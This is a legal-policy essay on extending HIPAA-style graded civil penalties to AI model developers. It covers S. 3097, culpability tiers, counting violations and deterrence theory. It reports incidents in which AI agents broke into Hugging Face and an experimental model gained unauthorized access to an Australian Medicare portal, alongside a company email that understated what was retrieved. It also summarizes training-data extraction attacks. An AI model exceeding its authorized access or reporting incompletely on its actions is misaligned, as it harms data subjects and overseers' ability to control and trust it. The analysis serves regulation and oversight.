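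Criminal law does apply to outsiders. HIPAA bans knowingly obtaining patients' records, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. Both laws depend on someone's state of mind, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove either crime against the company if no employee told the agent to enter the system or knew that it had.

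### S. 3097 as introduced

The *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (S. 3097) is the main attempt in Congress to extend HIPAA's penalties to companies outside HIPAA. Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it on November 4, 2025. Under the bill, HHS would write privacy, security and breach notification rules for "applicable health information", with protections at least as strong as HIPAA's. The term follows HIPAA's definition of health information but also covers information that no doctor or insurer ever held.

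The rules would bind regulated entities and their service providers. A regulated entity is a person or company that, alone or with others, "determines the purpose and means" of processing the information. The GDPR defines a controller in almost the same words. A service provider processes the information on a regulated entity's behalf, as DeepMind did for the Royal Free. The bill would make service providers liable to fines too.

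The definition covers much more than health apps. A developer that scrapes the web decides to train a model (the purpose) and chooses what to collect (the means). European regulators have treated OpenAI as the controller of its training data under the GDPR. An American court might be less sure that the definition covers such a developer. *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, the Senate HELP Committee's summary of the bill, gives health apps, wearable devices and other consumer health technology as examples, so a general web scraper could argue that Congress did not have it in mind.

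The definition also has no exemption for households or small businesses. Read literally, it makes a man who keeps a list of his mother's medicines on his laptop a regulated entity. HHS could exempt him by rule, but it would be safer to do so in the statute, as the GDPR does for purely personal activity.

The bill's definition excludes governments, those that process data for governments, and HIPAA's covered entities and business associates, presumably to avoid putting two sets of rules on the same records. But the exclusion covers whole companies, not just the records that other rules already protect.

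OpenAI is a business associate when it handles patient charts for a hospital. Read literally, the bill would then exclude the whole company, including its consumer chatbot. HIPAA would not cover the chatbot either, so a developer could escape both laws by signing one hospital contract. A court might avoid this result, because HIPAA defines a business associate "with respect to a covered entity", which suggests that a company has the status only for its hospital work. The drafter should still settle the point in the bill.

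The exclusion for government contractors has the same fault, and many large AI companies sell to governments. The exclusion also uses the term "covered data", which the bill does not define.

HIPAA lets an organization limit the privacy rules to the part of its work that they cover. A university that runs a hospital, for example, can designate the hospital as its covered part, and the rules then do not apply to the history department. The bill could treat an AI company similarly and exclude only the records it holds as a business associate.

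### The penalty clause

S. 3097 would apply subpart D of HIPAA's enforcement regulation to any regulated entity or service provider that violates the section directing HHS to write the rules, "in the same manner" as subpart D applies to HIPAA violations. The bill has no penalty table of its own. HIPAA's four penalty tiers, 30-day correction period and liability for agents would therefore apply, so a chatbot company could owe fines for what a contractor did with its users' records.

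Borrowing a whole subpart saves drafting work and gives companies past cases to study, but it also brings in the dispute over annual caps. Subpart D has a single cap for all four tiers, and HHS applies the lower caps only through its 2019 notice, which concerned HIPAA. Unless HHS extended that notice to the new companies, a chatbot company that made a careless mistake could face a cap 15 times as high as a hospital's.

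The clause leaves out subpart C, which contains OCR's powers to investigate, and subpart E, which contains the procedure for hearings. HHS would need to supply both through its new rules or find the authority elsewhere.

The table shows how the introduced bill would treat the five ways of getting health data.

| How the developer gets the data | Can OCR fine it under HIPAA? | Would S. 3097, as introduced, apply? |
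|---|---|---|
| Works for a hospital | Yes | No, because the bill excludes business associates |
| Runs a consumer chatbot | No | Yes, unless its hospital or government work excludes the whole company |
| Buys de-identified records | No | Only if the records do not meet the bill's standard |
| Scrapes or licenses identifiable data | No | Probably, though a general scraper could dispute it |
| Runs an agent that enters a hospital system uninvited | No | Unclear |

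The bill would treat records as de-identified only if the buyer had agreed in writing not to re-identify them. A developer that bought records without this agreement would hold applicable health information and could face fines for mishandling it.

The word "determines" in the bill could be read to include or exclude the developer of an uninvited agent. The developer could say that it never decided to process hospital records. HHS could answer that the developer chose to run the agent, set its limits and gave it access to the internet.

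The bill adopts HIPAA's preemption rule, under which federal law overrides a contrary state privacy law unless the state law is more stringent. Liu notes that the health privacy laws in Washington and Nevada would remain in force, so a developer would have to meet the federal standard everywhere and a higher one in some states.

### The version the committee reported

The committee approved the bill 22-0 on July 30, 2026, after replacing most of its text. Members adopted Cassidy's substitute by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026). The bill already had a Democratic cosponsor, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. Cassidy reported the new version, the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026), to the Senate on August 4.

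The biggest change for model developers is a mandate for rules on AI. The November bill would only have required HHS to publish guidance on how the "minimum necessary" standard, which limits a party to the information it needs for a task, applies to AI. According to *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, HHS would now have to issue binding rules on data used to train, validate and operate models, and review them at least every three years. Data used to operate models includes the records that a deployed chatbot reads during a conversation.

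A hospital clerk needs the patient's name, the treatment and the price to send a bill, but it is hard to say how much data a model needs. A developer can nearly always argue that more training data would improve its model, so a rule that let developers define their own needs would not restrict them much. HHS could require developers to show that de-identified or synthetic records would not be enough.

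The substitute also tightens de-identification. Removing HIPAA's 18 listed identifiers would no longer be enough by itself, and the holder would have to meet at least the expert standard. Alston & Bird reports a new ban on re-identification, which HHS could enforce with civil penalties. The ban would help against buyers that re-identify records, even if their contracts allow it.

Other changes narrow the bill to exclude information that certain other federal laws already regulate, including bank, student and substance use treatment records, as well as data covered by the rules for research on human subjects. Excluding types of information is better drafting than excluding whole companies. The research exclusion still needs care, since developers often obtain hospital records through research projects.

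The new text keeps civil penalties. It penalizes re-identification and requires HHS and the FTC to agree within 180 days on which agency takes the lead, so that they do not both fine a company for the same conduct. Alston & Bird does not quote the penalty clause, so the "in the same manner" wording is certain only for the November 2025 version. If the committee changed it, the tiers and caps for developers could differ from HIPAA's.

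The full Senate does not appear to have acted on S. 3097 since the bill was placed on its calendar on August 4, the latest action listed on a benefits association's tracking page (IFEBP, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*). Around the start of October, the Senate passed a different Cassidy bill, on health care cybersecurity (Greig 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*). S. 3097 will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Cassidy is also leaving the Senate. On November 3 he congratulated "Senator-elect Letlow" of Louisiana in a post reproduced on Votewiser's page *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator*.

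If the bill passed, HHS would have 18 months to write the main rules, and companies would probably challenge them. Liu notes that a federal judge in Texas struck down HHS's last expansion of health privacy, a 2024 rule on reproductive health records, after about a year. Liu expects an agency that fears lawsuits to write narrow rules that stay close to what the statute names. Legislators who want the law to cover web scraping or AI agents should therefore name them in the statute.

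### Three ways to draft coverage

A legislature could define coverage by **status**, as HIPAA does, and add model developers to the list. Companies would know in advance whether the law applied to them, and the agency would know whom to inspect. But the list would not cover the data broker that assembles records and sells them to developers, or perhaps the retailer that adapts a free model for its pharmacy customers. A company can also have more than one status, which caused the problem with the exclusions in S. 3097.

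A legislature could instead define coverage by **data**, so that duties apply to whoever holds the record. Washington's law, the GDPR and most of S. 3097 work this way. This works well for chatbots and licensed records, but less well for information that reveals someone's health only after analysis. An essay in The Regulatory Review gives the example of GPS data that show regular visits to a methadone clinic. Washington's law and the reported version of S. 3097 both cover precise location data that could indicate an attempt to get care. But a model may infer pregnancy from shopping or depression from writing style, and a legislature cannot list every such source.

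A data test can also cover too much. The National Law Review warns that plaintiffs may treat any app that tracks location continuously as a collector of health data. Almost every large collection of web text contains some health details, so the test would cover nearly every developer of a general model. Liu raises the related problem that a single category of health data gives a step count the same protection as a fertility log.

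The last option is to prohibit **conduct**, whoever does it. The law could ban re-identifying patients, taking records from a health system without permission, or training on records that the developer knows are stolen. Of the three approaches, only this one clearly covers the uninvited agent. But it would miss failures that come before any harm. OCR fined Gulf Coast Pain Consultants for four missing safeguards, not for the disclosure itself. A law that only banned certain acts would not require a developer to assess its risks, limit staff access or delete old records. It would also miss any harmful act the legislature had not thought of.

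These approaches work better together. A data test can determine who owes continuing duties, such as security and deletion, and a short list of banned acts can apply to everyone. Status still helps decide which rules govern a particular record. If the law excluded records that HIPAA already protects, rather than the companies that hold them, OpenAI would answer to HIPAA for the lab results it holds for a hospital and to the new law for the copy that the patient linked to her own account.

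## Grading what the developer knew

Suppose a law applied HIPAA's graded penalties to model developers, and the agency found that one of them had trained on patient records it had no right to use. The agency would then have to work out what the developer knew. That is fairly easy with a hospital, whose own staff wrote the charts. But a developer may have collected billions of pages that no employee has read, so it can often truthfully say it did not know what was in them.

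### Why grade at all

The usual argument for grading is fairness. Suppose two developers train on the same stolen clinic files. One bought them from a broker who had forged the patients' consent forms, while staff at the other downloaded them from a hackers' forum, knowing they were stolen. A flat fine would treat the two developers alike. For much the same reason, American courts generally reserve punitive damages for the worst conduct.

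Grading can also give companies a reason to take care. A flat fine also does this to some extent, since a careful company breaks the law less often, but it works badly when some violation is nearly certain. A developer that trains on billions of web pages will probably let in a few private medical records, however good its filter is. If those few records are enough to bring a flat fine to its annual cap, a better filter won't reduce the fine. Under a graded scheme, a better filter can still keep the developer in a lower tier.

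A third benefit is that companies have more reason to report their own mistakes. A developer that reports a fault gives the government evidence against itself, and may be more willing to do so if prompt action lowers the fine. Governments depend on these reports. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Australian prime minister's department, concluded that developers can see more of their models' behavior and emerging risks than anyone else. HIPAA encourages reporting only indirectly, because its 30-day rule rewards correcting a violation but gives no set discount for admitting one.

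### What grading costs

For a flat fine, an agency has to prove only that a violation happened, but to grade the fine it also has to reconstruct what people inside the company knew, using messages and logs that the company holds. An incident in July 2026 shows how much work this can take. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to study one week of the events. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

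Graded penalties can also give a careful company little reason to cut back on a risky activity. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that people who pay only when they are careless have no reason to do less of an activity that causes harm even when they are careful. If a developer collects ten times as much text with the same good filter, roughly ten times as many private records will get through. If careful developers pay almost nothing in penalties, patients bear that harm.

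The most serious objection is that a company can stay in a low tier by not looking for violations. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, described a version of this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that polices its own staff can raise its expected penalties, because it finds offenses that the government might have missed.

Under HIPAA's 2019 caps, a party that knew of a violation and did nothing can pay 60 times as much as one that could not have known. That difference could strongly tempt a developer not to look for a problem it expects to be expensive to fix.

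### HIPAA's answer

HIPAA treats a party as knowing what reasonable diligence would have shown it. A developer that should have checked its data would therefore not qualify for the lowest penalty tier, even if it never checked. HHS has explained that a party cannot claim ignorance if it failed to learn its duties or to investigate complaints and other signs of trouble.

The difference between what a company knew and what it should have known would have mattered in the Hugging Face case. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. But *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, found that the company had missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behavior. Under HIPAA's test, missed warnings can count against a company, as knowledge does.

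The test reduces the incentive not to look for violations but doesn't remove it. A developer that carelessly failed to look falls into the reasonable cause tier, where the cap is about a fifteenth of the highest one. OCR can apply a higher tier only by proving willful neglect. A developer that looks, finds a violation and corrects it within 30 days usually pays no penalty. Checking is therefore still the better choice when the fix is quick, but developers remain tempted not to look when the fix is slow.

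The standard is also vague. It requires the care expected "under similar circumstances", and a developer could argue that no competitor screens its data any better. American courts have rejected that kind of argument before. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard.

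Under the regulation on eCFR, the lowest tier applies when "it is established" that the party could not have known, but the tier definitions do not specify which side must establish this. A law for developers could presume reasonable cause unless the developer produces records of its diligence. This would put the burden on the developer, as HIPAA does for the 30-day defense, and make grading easier because the developer already has the evidence.

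### What diligence could mean for a developer

A developer can judge a dataset first by a record of where it came from, when, and under what license or consent. Data from a hackers' forum is suspect whatever it contains. Some laws already push developers to keep such records. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. This requirement makes it hard for a developer to claim that it never checked for personal information.

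Source records do not always show that data came from a medical file. In 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine found that LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images that developers have used to train image generators, included photos from her medical file. Her doctor had taken them years earlier. LAION-5B lists the web address of each image, but the address did not show that the photos came from a doctor's file.

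The developer can also screen the data itself, with software that looks for names next to diagnoses, record numbers or the layout of a hospital form. Suppose it screens a billion pages, of which 100,000 contain private medical records, with a filter that catches 99% of those pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would catch 99,000 of the private pages and miss 1,000. It would also flag about 10 million harmless pages, such as obituaries and medical textbooks, so only about one flagged page in 100 would contain private records. That is too many pages to check by hand, but the developer could delete everything flagged and lose only about 1% of its text, although that 1% might include much of the useful medical writing.

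After training, the developer can test whether the model reproduces the records, for example by giving it the opening of a training document and checking whether it continues word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of them with people's names and contact details. Carlini and others had earlier proposed planting invented secrets in the training data and measuring how readily the model reproduces them, which lets a developer test for memorization without using a real patient's record.

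A test may find no leaked data because the test was weak. Eric Lehman and colleagues trained a language model on hospital notes in 2021 and could not extract meaningful amounts of sensitive information with simple methods, but they warned that better attacks might succeed. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that an unusual prompt could make ChatGPT output thousands of training passages, though it had seemed to leak very little under ordinary questioning. A diligent developer should probably try the extraction methods that researchers have published.

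User reports are the easiest way for a developer to learn about misuse. If a man reports that a chatbot gave him his neighbor's diagnosis, the developer has a specific warning and, under HHS's explanation of diligence, has to investigate. A developer with hundreds of millions of users also needs a way to get such reports to someone who can act on them.

The standard can vary with a company's size, since "similar circumstances" plausibly include its resources. A three-person startup that adapts an open model would not need to run the tests expected of OpenAI. It could reasonably rely on the original developer's published results if it had read them.

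### Whose knowledge counts

Companies know things only through people, so a law has to specify whose knowledge counts. Under HIPAA's broad breach notification rule, a hospital has discovered a breach once any workforce member or agent, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The general law of agency is slightly narrower and usually counts only what employees learn about matters within their jobs. Under either rule, if an engineer files a report that the model is printing patients' names, the company probably knows, even if no manager opens the report.

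A developer's knowledge is harder to grade when no single employee has all the facts. Suppose one engineer knows that a folder came from a certain website, and a company lawyer knows that the site hosts stolen files, but the two have never spoken. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury combine what separate employees knew. Another federal appeals court rejected that approach in 2010 in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC. This dispute matters less under HIPAA's scheme, because OCR can argue that a diligent company would have put the two facts together.

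A developer may also know that its dataset contains patients' posts but wrongly believe that the law allows it to use them. Under HIPAA, that belief protects a party only if reasonable diligence would not have corrected it. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, has suggested that this kind of ignorance is common. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White quotes her as saying that AI companies "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

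### When the model acts on its own

Under HIPAA, a party is liable for what its agents do within the scope of their work, following the federal common law of agency. An agent in this legal sense, unlike in AI, is a person or organization that has agreed to act for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly.

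On this view, OCR would not need agency law to hold a business associate liable when its model sent out patient records, because the company would have disclosed them itself, just as if a faulty mailing program had sent them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong answers, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for them. California has gone further with a statute that, since January 2026, has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

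If a court did treat an AI system as a legal agent, the developer could argue that the system had acted outside the scope of its work. That argument would often fail, because employees who break the rules to finish an assigned job generally remain within the scope of employment, and an AI agent that breaks into a computer system to complete its task looks much the same. A legislature could settle the question itself by providing that an AI system's act counts as the act of the company that operates it.

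The operator will not always be the developer. If a hospital sets an OpenAI agent to work on its own records, the hospital is the operator, and OpenAI is liable for its own failures as a business associate. Deciding whose act it was does not settle the penalty tier, which depends on what people at the company knew. A model's log may show that it got past a login page, but the company does not count as knowing this until someone there reads the log or a diligent company would have read it.

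### Four developers

Suppose a law requires developers to screen their training data for identifiable health records and bans training on those records without the patients' consent. HIPAA's tiers might then apply as follows.

**Could not have known.** A developer buys 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The seller certifies that actors invented all the conversations, but it has mixed in 300 real ones with the names changed. The developer checks the seller, reads a sample of 2,000, screens the rest and tests the finished model. The sample probably contains about three of the real conversations, but they read like the others.

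**Reasonable cause.** A developer collects web pages and screens them for medical records, but does not check the sources against public lists of leaked files. Its collection includes a clinic's patient list that hackers had posted online a year earlier. News reports had named the site, so a routine check would have found the list.

**Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days.** Managers skip the screening to meet a launch date, although the company's lawyers have told them the law requires it. A week into training, an engineer finds patient files in the data. Within 30 days of skipping the screening, the company stops the run, deletes the files and the partly trained model, and starts again with screened data.

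**Willful neglect, not corrected.** The engineer reports the same files, and managers postpone the matter until after the launch. The company removes the files five months later, when a journalist calls.

The third case is narrower for developers than it looks, because the 30 days can start before the company knows of the violation. If managers skipped screening that would have found the files on the first day, and no engineer found them for five months, the company would be in the top tier even if it acted within hours of learning, because the 30 days would already have passed. A hospital usually learns of a misdirected file much sooner, so it has a better chance of correcting the error in time.

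### The Medicare portal incident

The 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal is a useful test of these time limits because the public record includes unusually exact dates. HIPAA did not apply, since the agency was Australian, OpenAI was not a business associate, and the company found no evidence that its model had accessed anyone's medical records.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on skin medicines in Victoria. OpenAI was testing the model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI said it had not authorized this.

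Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The model got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that date and 83 days after the access.

Suppose HIPAA had applied, the model had taken patients' records, and OpenAI had been the agency's business associate. A business associate must tell its client about a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. As with the 30-day correction period, the 60 days start when the company knew or should have known. The table applies this rule to three possible discovery dates. The middle date, 13 July, is an illustration. It was the last day of the week that METR and Redwood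 studied in the Hugging Face case, which led OpenAI to review its earlier tests.

| When OpenAI knew or should have known | Likely tier | Last day to correct | Last day to give notice | Email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, if proper monitoring would have caught the model at once | Reasonable cause, or uncorrected willful neglect if the lack of monitoring was reckless | 18 July | 18 August | 23 days late |
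| 13 July, if the Hugging Face incident should have led to an immediate check | Lowest tier for the access, reasonable cause for keeping the files afterwards | 11 August | 11 September | One day to spare |
| 12 August, if nobody could have found it sooner | Lowest tier, with no fine if OpenAI had corrected everything in time | 10 September | 11 October | 31 days to spare |

On the same facts, OpenAI could owe nothing or face the top tier, depending on when a diligent company would have noticed.

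OpenAI's best argument for August is that its review covered billions of test and training runs, and one bad run is hard to find among so many. Other facts favor June. Before it turned to the Medicare portal, the model had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency, which is the kind of event a monitoring system could flag. Smalley and Greig (2026) also report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has acknowledged its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

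A regulator should be careful with that last admission. Federal courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies might otherwise put off making them. The admission does suggest that such monitoring was possible. Anthropic had similar incidents that summer, so OpenAI could argue that nobody in the industry was watching closely enough, but the tug owner lost with that argument in 1932. A company that gives an experimental model live internet access without its usual safeguards has good reason to watch it. June therefore seems the better date, though OpenAI would surely contest it.

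OpenAI's position on the August date is weaker than it appears in the table. Counting from 12 August, the period would have ended on the day of the email, but the record shows only that the company had documented the incident by 12 August. If a member of the security team had known even a day earlier, the email would have missed the deadline.

The email alone would not have corrected the violation either. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its statement on 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace the credentials.

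The 60 days are also only an outer limit. OpenAI told the Australian public that it had waited so that it could give the government a full account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologized for how it had handled its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). HIPAA prohibits unreasonable delay, so a wait of 29 days could be a violation even though it is well inside the limit.

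The recipient's knowledge matters too. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and Services Australia's security staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, on 11 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told Australian lawmakers that contacting officials directly would have been more appropriate. A US hospital in Services Australia's position would have had its own deadline for telling patients, and OCR could have asked whether a diligent hospital would have read the message the day it arrived.

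### The European rule

European regulators cannot fine a company under the GDPR unless it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice of the European Union established this in December 2023 in a case involving Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the company about €14.5 million in 2019 for keeping tenants' personal data longer than it needed to. A Berlin court had ended the case, partly because the authority had not tied the offense to a particular manager.

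The Court of Justice held that the authority could fine the company directly, without first identifying a responsible individual, and even if the managers had neither acted nor known about the violation. But the authority had to show fault. It could do so by showing that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR. This is close to HIPAA's standard of what a party should have known.

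In a second judgment that day, about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the court held that a controller can also be liable for what its processor does on its behalf, with exceptions including when the processor acts for its own purposes. A developer might compare a disobedient AI system to such a processor. The comparison is weak because a program is not a separate legal person, but a drafter could still rule it out in a sentence.

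Under the EU's AI Act, authorities also weigh whether a violation was intentional or negligent, among other factors, when they set a fine. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission must find intent or negligence before it can impose any fine.

HIPAA is stricter than European law on paper, because OCR can fine a party that was not at fault. The difference is small in practice, because a faultless party that misses the 30-day correction period has usually become careless by then. European law has no separate penalty tiers for careless and deliberate violations, so regulators decide how much that distinction should affect the fine, within one wide range whose upper limit can depend on the company's turnover. This gives them more freedom than OCR has but makes fines harder to predict.

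### A separate duty to test

The main way to deal with companies that don't check for misuse is to make checking a separate duty. HIPAA already requires hospitals to conduct a risk analysis, and OCR separately penalized the failure to do one in the Colorado and Gulf Coast cases. HIPAA also requires hospitals to review records of system activity regularly.

A law could require developers to keep source records, screen their data, test each model for memorization before release, monitor their agents and investigate complaints. A developer that skipped a test would owe a penalty even if its model never leaked a record. The violation would be easier to prove than a developer's state of mind, because the agency could check whether a test report existed.

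Australia may do something similar for AI in general. The government plans to require breach reporting and independent checks of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). It is also considering a criminal offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported in November. Prosecutors would then have less need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm.

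A duty to test works only if the penalty for skipping the test is large enough. Under HIPAA's tiers, a developer that carelessly skipped it would face only one more fine at the reasonable cause cap, far less than it risks by finding a problem and not fixing it. If the law treated a missing test as willful neglect unless the developer had a good explanation, the two penalties would be about the same, and developers would gain little by not testing.

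Developers might respond by running weak tests and filing the clean results. An agency could prescribe the methods and update them as researchers publish better attacks, or require an outside tester to do the work. Some developers would also worry that an honest report could be used as evidence against them. To address this problem, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that the penalty be set high, then reduced for companies that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate. The law could promise developers a fixed reduction if their own tests revealed the violation and they told the agency promptly.

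Testing also puts privacy at risk, because someone has to keep real patients' records and compare them with the model's answers to find out whether it memorized them. Testing with invented records avoids this, but it shows only how readily the model memorizes in general, not which patients' records got past the filter.

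## Counting violations and setting the amount

A culpability tier sets only the penalty for each violation, so the total also depends on the number of violations. A hospital that sends 500 patients' records to the wrong vendor has committed 500 violations, but the count is less clear when a developer has trained a model on a huge body of text.

Suppose a company runs a consumer chatbot and trains on the health chats of one million users without their authorization. This breaks one provision of a law that copies HIPAA's penalties, and it all happens in one calendar year. The users had an average of 12 chats each. Training took 60 days and three runs, and it produced two models.

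### Choosing the unit

The agency could count violations by person, chat, day, training run or model. The table shows what each choice would cost a developer, before any annual cap, in the reasonable cause tier, where the penalty for one violation is between $1,461 and $73,011.

| Unit | Violations | Total at the minimum | Total at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,000,000 | $1.46 billion | $73 billion |
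| Chat | 12,000,000 | $17.5 billion | $876 billion |
| Day of training | 60 | $87,660 | $4,380,660 |
| Training run | 3 | $4,383 | $219,033 |
| Model | 2 | $2,922 | $146,022 |

Under the counting rule on eCFR, OCR would probably count one million violations, because a ban on using people's data without their permission protects each person.

Counting violations by person is also the hardest method to manipulate. Users can start a new chat for every question, and software cuts long texts into pieces before training, so the number of "records" depends partly on the developer's technical choices. Illinois had a similar problem with its biometric privacy law and amended it in 2024 to count damages by person instead of by scan.

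Counting violations by the day works for a continuing duty, such as keeping records of where data came from. For training, it would favor companies with more chips, because they finish sooner. A slow run on ten people's chats could draw a larger fine than a fast run on a million people's. Counting runs or models has a similar flaw, because the fine would be the same however many people's data was used. Counting models makes sense for a duty to test each model before release.

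Counting people can be difficult when the text comes from the web, where one post may describe the writer's mother and two accounts may belong to the same man. HIPAA lets OCR rely on a statistical sample. Suppose a developer has 50 million documents, and the agency reads 2,000 at random and finds that 40 of them each contain identifiable health details about one person. It could estimate that the full collection has about a million such documents, with a margin of error of roughly 300,000. It would still need to allow for people who appear in more than one document.

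### What the annual cap does to the tiers

Under HIPAA's annual cap, that margin of error would not change the fine. The next table applies HHS's January 2026 minimum penalty for each tier to the million users.

| Culpability tier | Violations needed to reach the regulation's cap | Total without a cap | Fine under the regulation's cap | Fine under the 2019 notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not have known | 15,106 | $145 million | $2,190,294 | $36,505 |
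| Reasonable cause | 1,500 | $1.46 billion | $2,190,294 | $146,053 |
| Willful neglect, corrected | 150 | $14.6 billion | $2,190,294 | $365,052 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | 30 | $73 billion | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The regulation sets the same cap for all four tiers. Once penalties reached it, a developer deceived by a data seller would owe as much as one whose managers knew they had no permission and went ahead. The developer's degree of fault would then affect only whether it could use the 30-day defense.

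Some limit is necessary, since a fine without a cap could reach $73 billion, which few companies could survive. But a careless developer reaches the cap with its 1,500th user.

Under the lower caps that HHS adopted in its 2019 notice, the maximum penalty again depends on the degree of blame, but the amounts are even smaller. They come to about 4 cents a person in the lowest tier, 15 cents for ordinary carelessness and $2.19 for the worst conduct.

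An agency can raise the total by finding violations of more provisions. Suppose the developer also failed to screen its data and to keep records of its sources, and all three failures ran through two calendar years. Three provisions over two years make six annual caps, which total $13,141,764 under the regulation. Under the 2019 notice, the six caps would total $876,318 for a careless developer.

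The total therefore depends on how finely the legislature divides the developer's duties. One broad duty to protect health data produces one cap a year, while ten specific duties can produce ten. The total also depends on when the violations occur. A three-week training run that starts on December 20 could use up two years' caps, while the same run in March would use up one.

### How large a fine would deter?

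Economists have a standard theory of how large a fine should be. Jeremy Bentham had the basic idea in 1789, and Gary Becker revived the subject in 1968 with *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974). Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain the theory in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in an economics dictionary.

They start from a violator who weighs its gain against the fine it expects to pay. If the chance of a penalty is *p* and the fine is *F*, the expected payment is *p* × *F*. The law wants that payment to equal the harm, *h*, so that nobody breaks the rule unless the gain is greater than the harm. Setting *p* × *F* equal to *h* gives:

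*F* = *h* / *p*

Suppose the average harm in the chatbot example is $50 a person. One user in 100 might lose $5,000, perhaps because the model reveals a diagnosis to an employer, while the rest lose nothing. The total harm is $50 million. If regulators catch one such developer in four, the fine should be $200 million, about 91 times HIPAA's highest annual cap.

A developer with a one-in-four chance of paying a $200 million penalty has an expected penalty of $50 million, which equals the harm to its users. At the same odds, HIPAA's cap reduces the expected penalty to about $548,000, or 55 cents a person. If the chats are worth $1 million to the company, it can expect to profit from using them, even though its users lose $50 million.

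Nobody has measured the $50 or the one-in-four chance, but the gap is so wide that the exact numbers don't matter much. At $5 of harm a person, the fine would still be $20 million, nine times the cap. The cap would be about right only if the harm were 55 cents a person. Citing more provisions over more years would not close the gap either, since the agency would need 92 caps to reach $200 million.

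A fine of that size would have a precedent in the United States. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle FTC charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

The theory also supports counting violations by the number of people affected. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a polluter who can release a little waste into a river or a lot. If the penalty is the same for both, the polluter has no reason to release less. Similarly, under HIPAA's cap, a developer that already plans to use 1,500 people's chats has no reason to avoid using more.

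Becker also argued that, because catching violators costs money, a government can save by catching fewer and fining them more. A $400 million fine and a one-in-eight chance of being caught deter as well as a $200 million fine and a one-in-four chance. This would appeal to an agency with few investigators, but the fine can't exceed what the violator is able to pay. Polinsky and Shavell add that very large, rare fines are a poor choice when violators are averse to risk.

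The formula has no term for culpability, which the penalty tiers are based on, but culpability still affects the fine by changing the chance of being caught. A developer that knows it is breaking the law is more likely to hide the evidence, which lowers that chance and raises the right fine. The formula also implies a discount for self-reporting. A developer that reports itself has a 100% chance of being caught, so its fine should be $50 million instead of $200 million.

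### Objections to a fine based on harm

Harm from a loss of privacy is hard to value. Most people whose chats end up in a training set will never know it, and those who are harmed may not learn the cause. OCR had no evidence of harm even in the Colorado and Gulf Coast cases.

The usual solution is to set a fixed amount per person in the statute, as HIPAA already does with its minimums. The lowest minimum, $145 a person, would come to $145 million for the million users, not far from the $200 million that the formula gives. HIPAA's rates are therefore high enough to deter a large developer, and in some tiers far too high, but the cap keeps the fine small.

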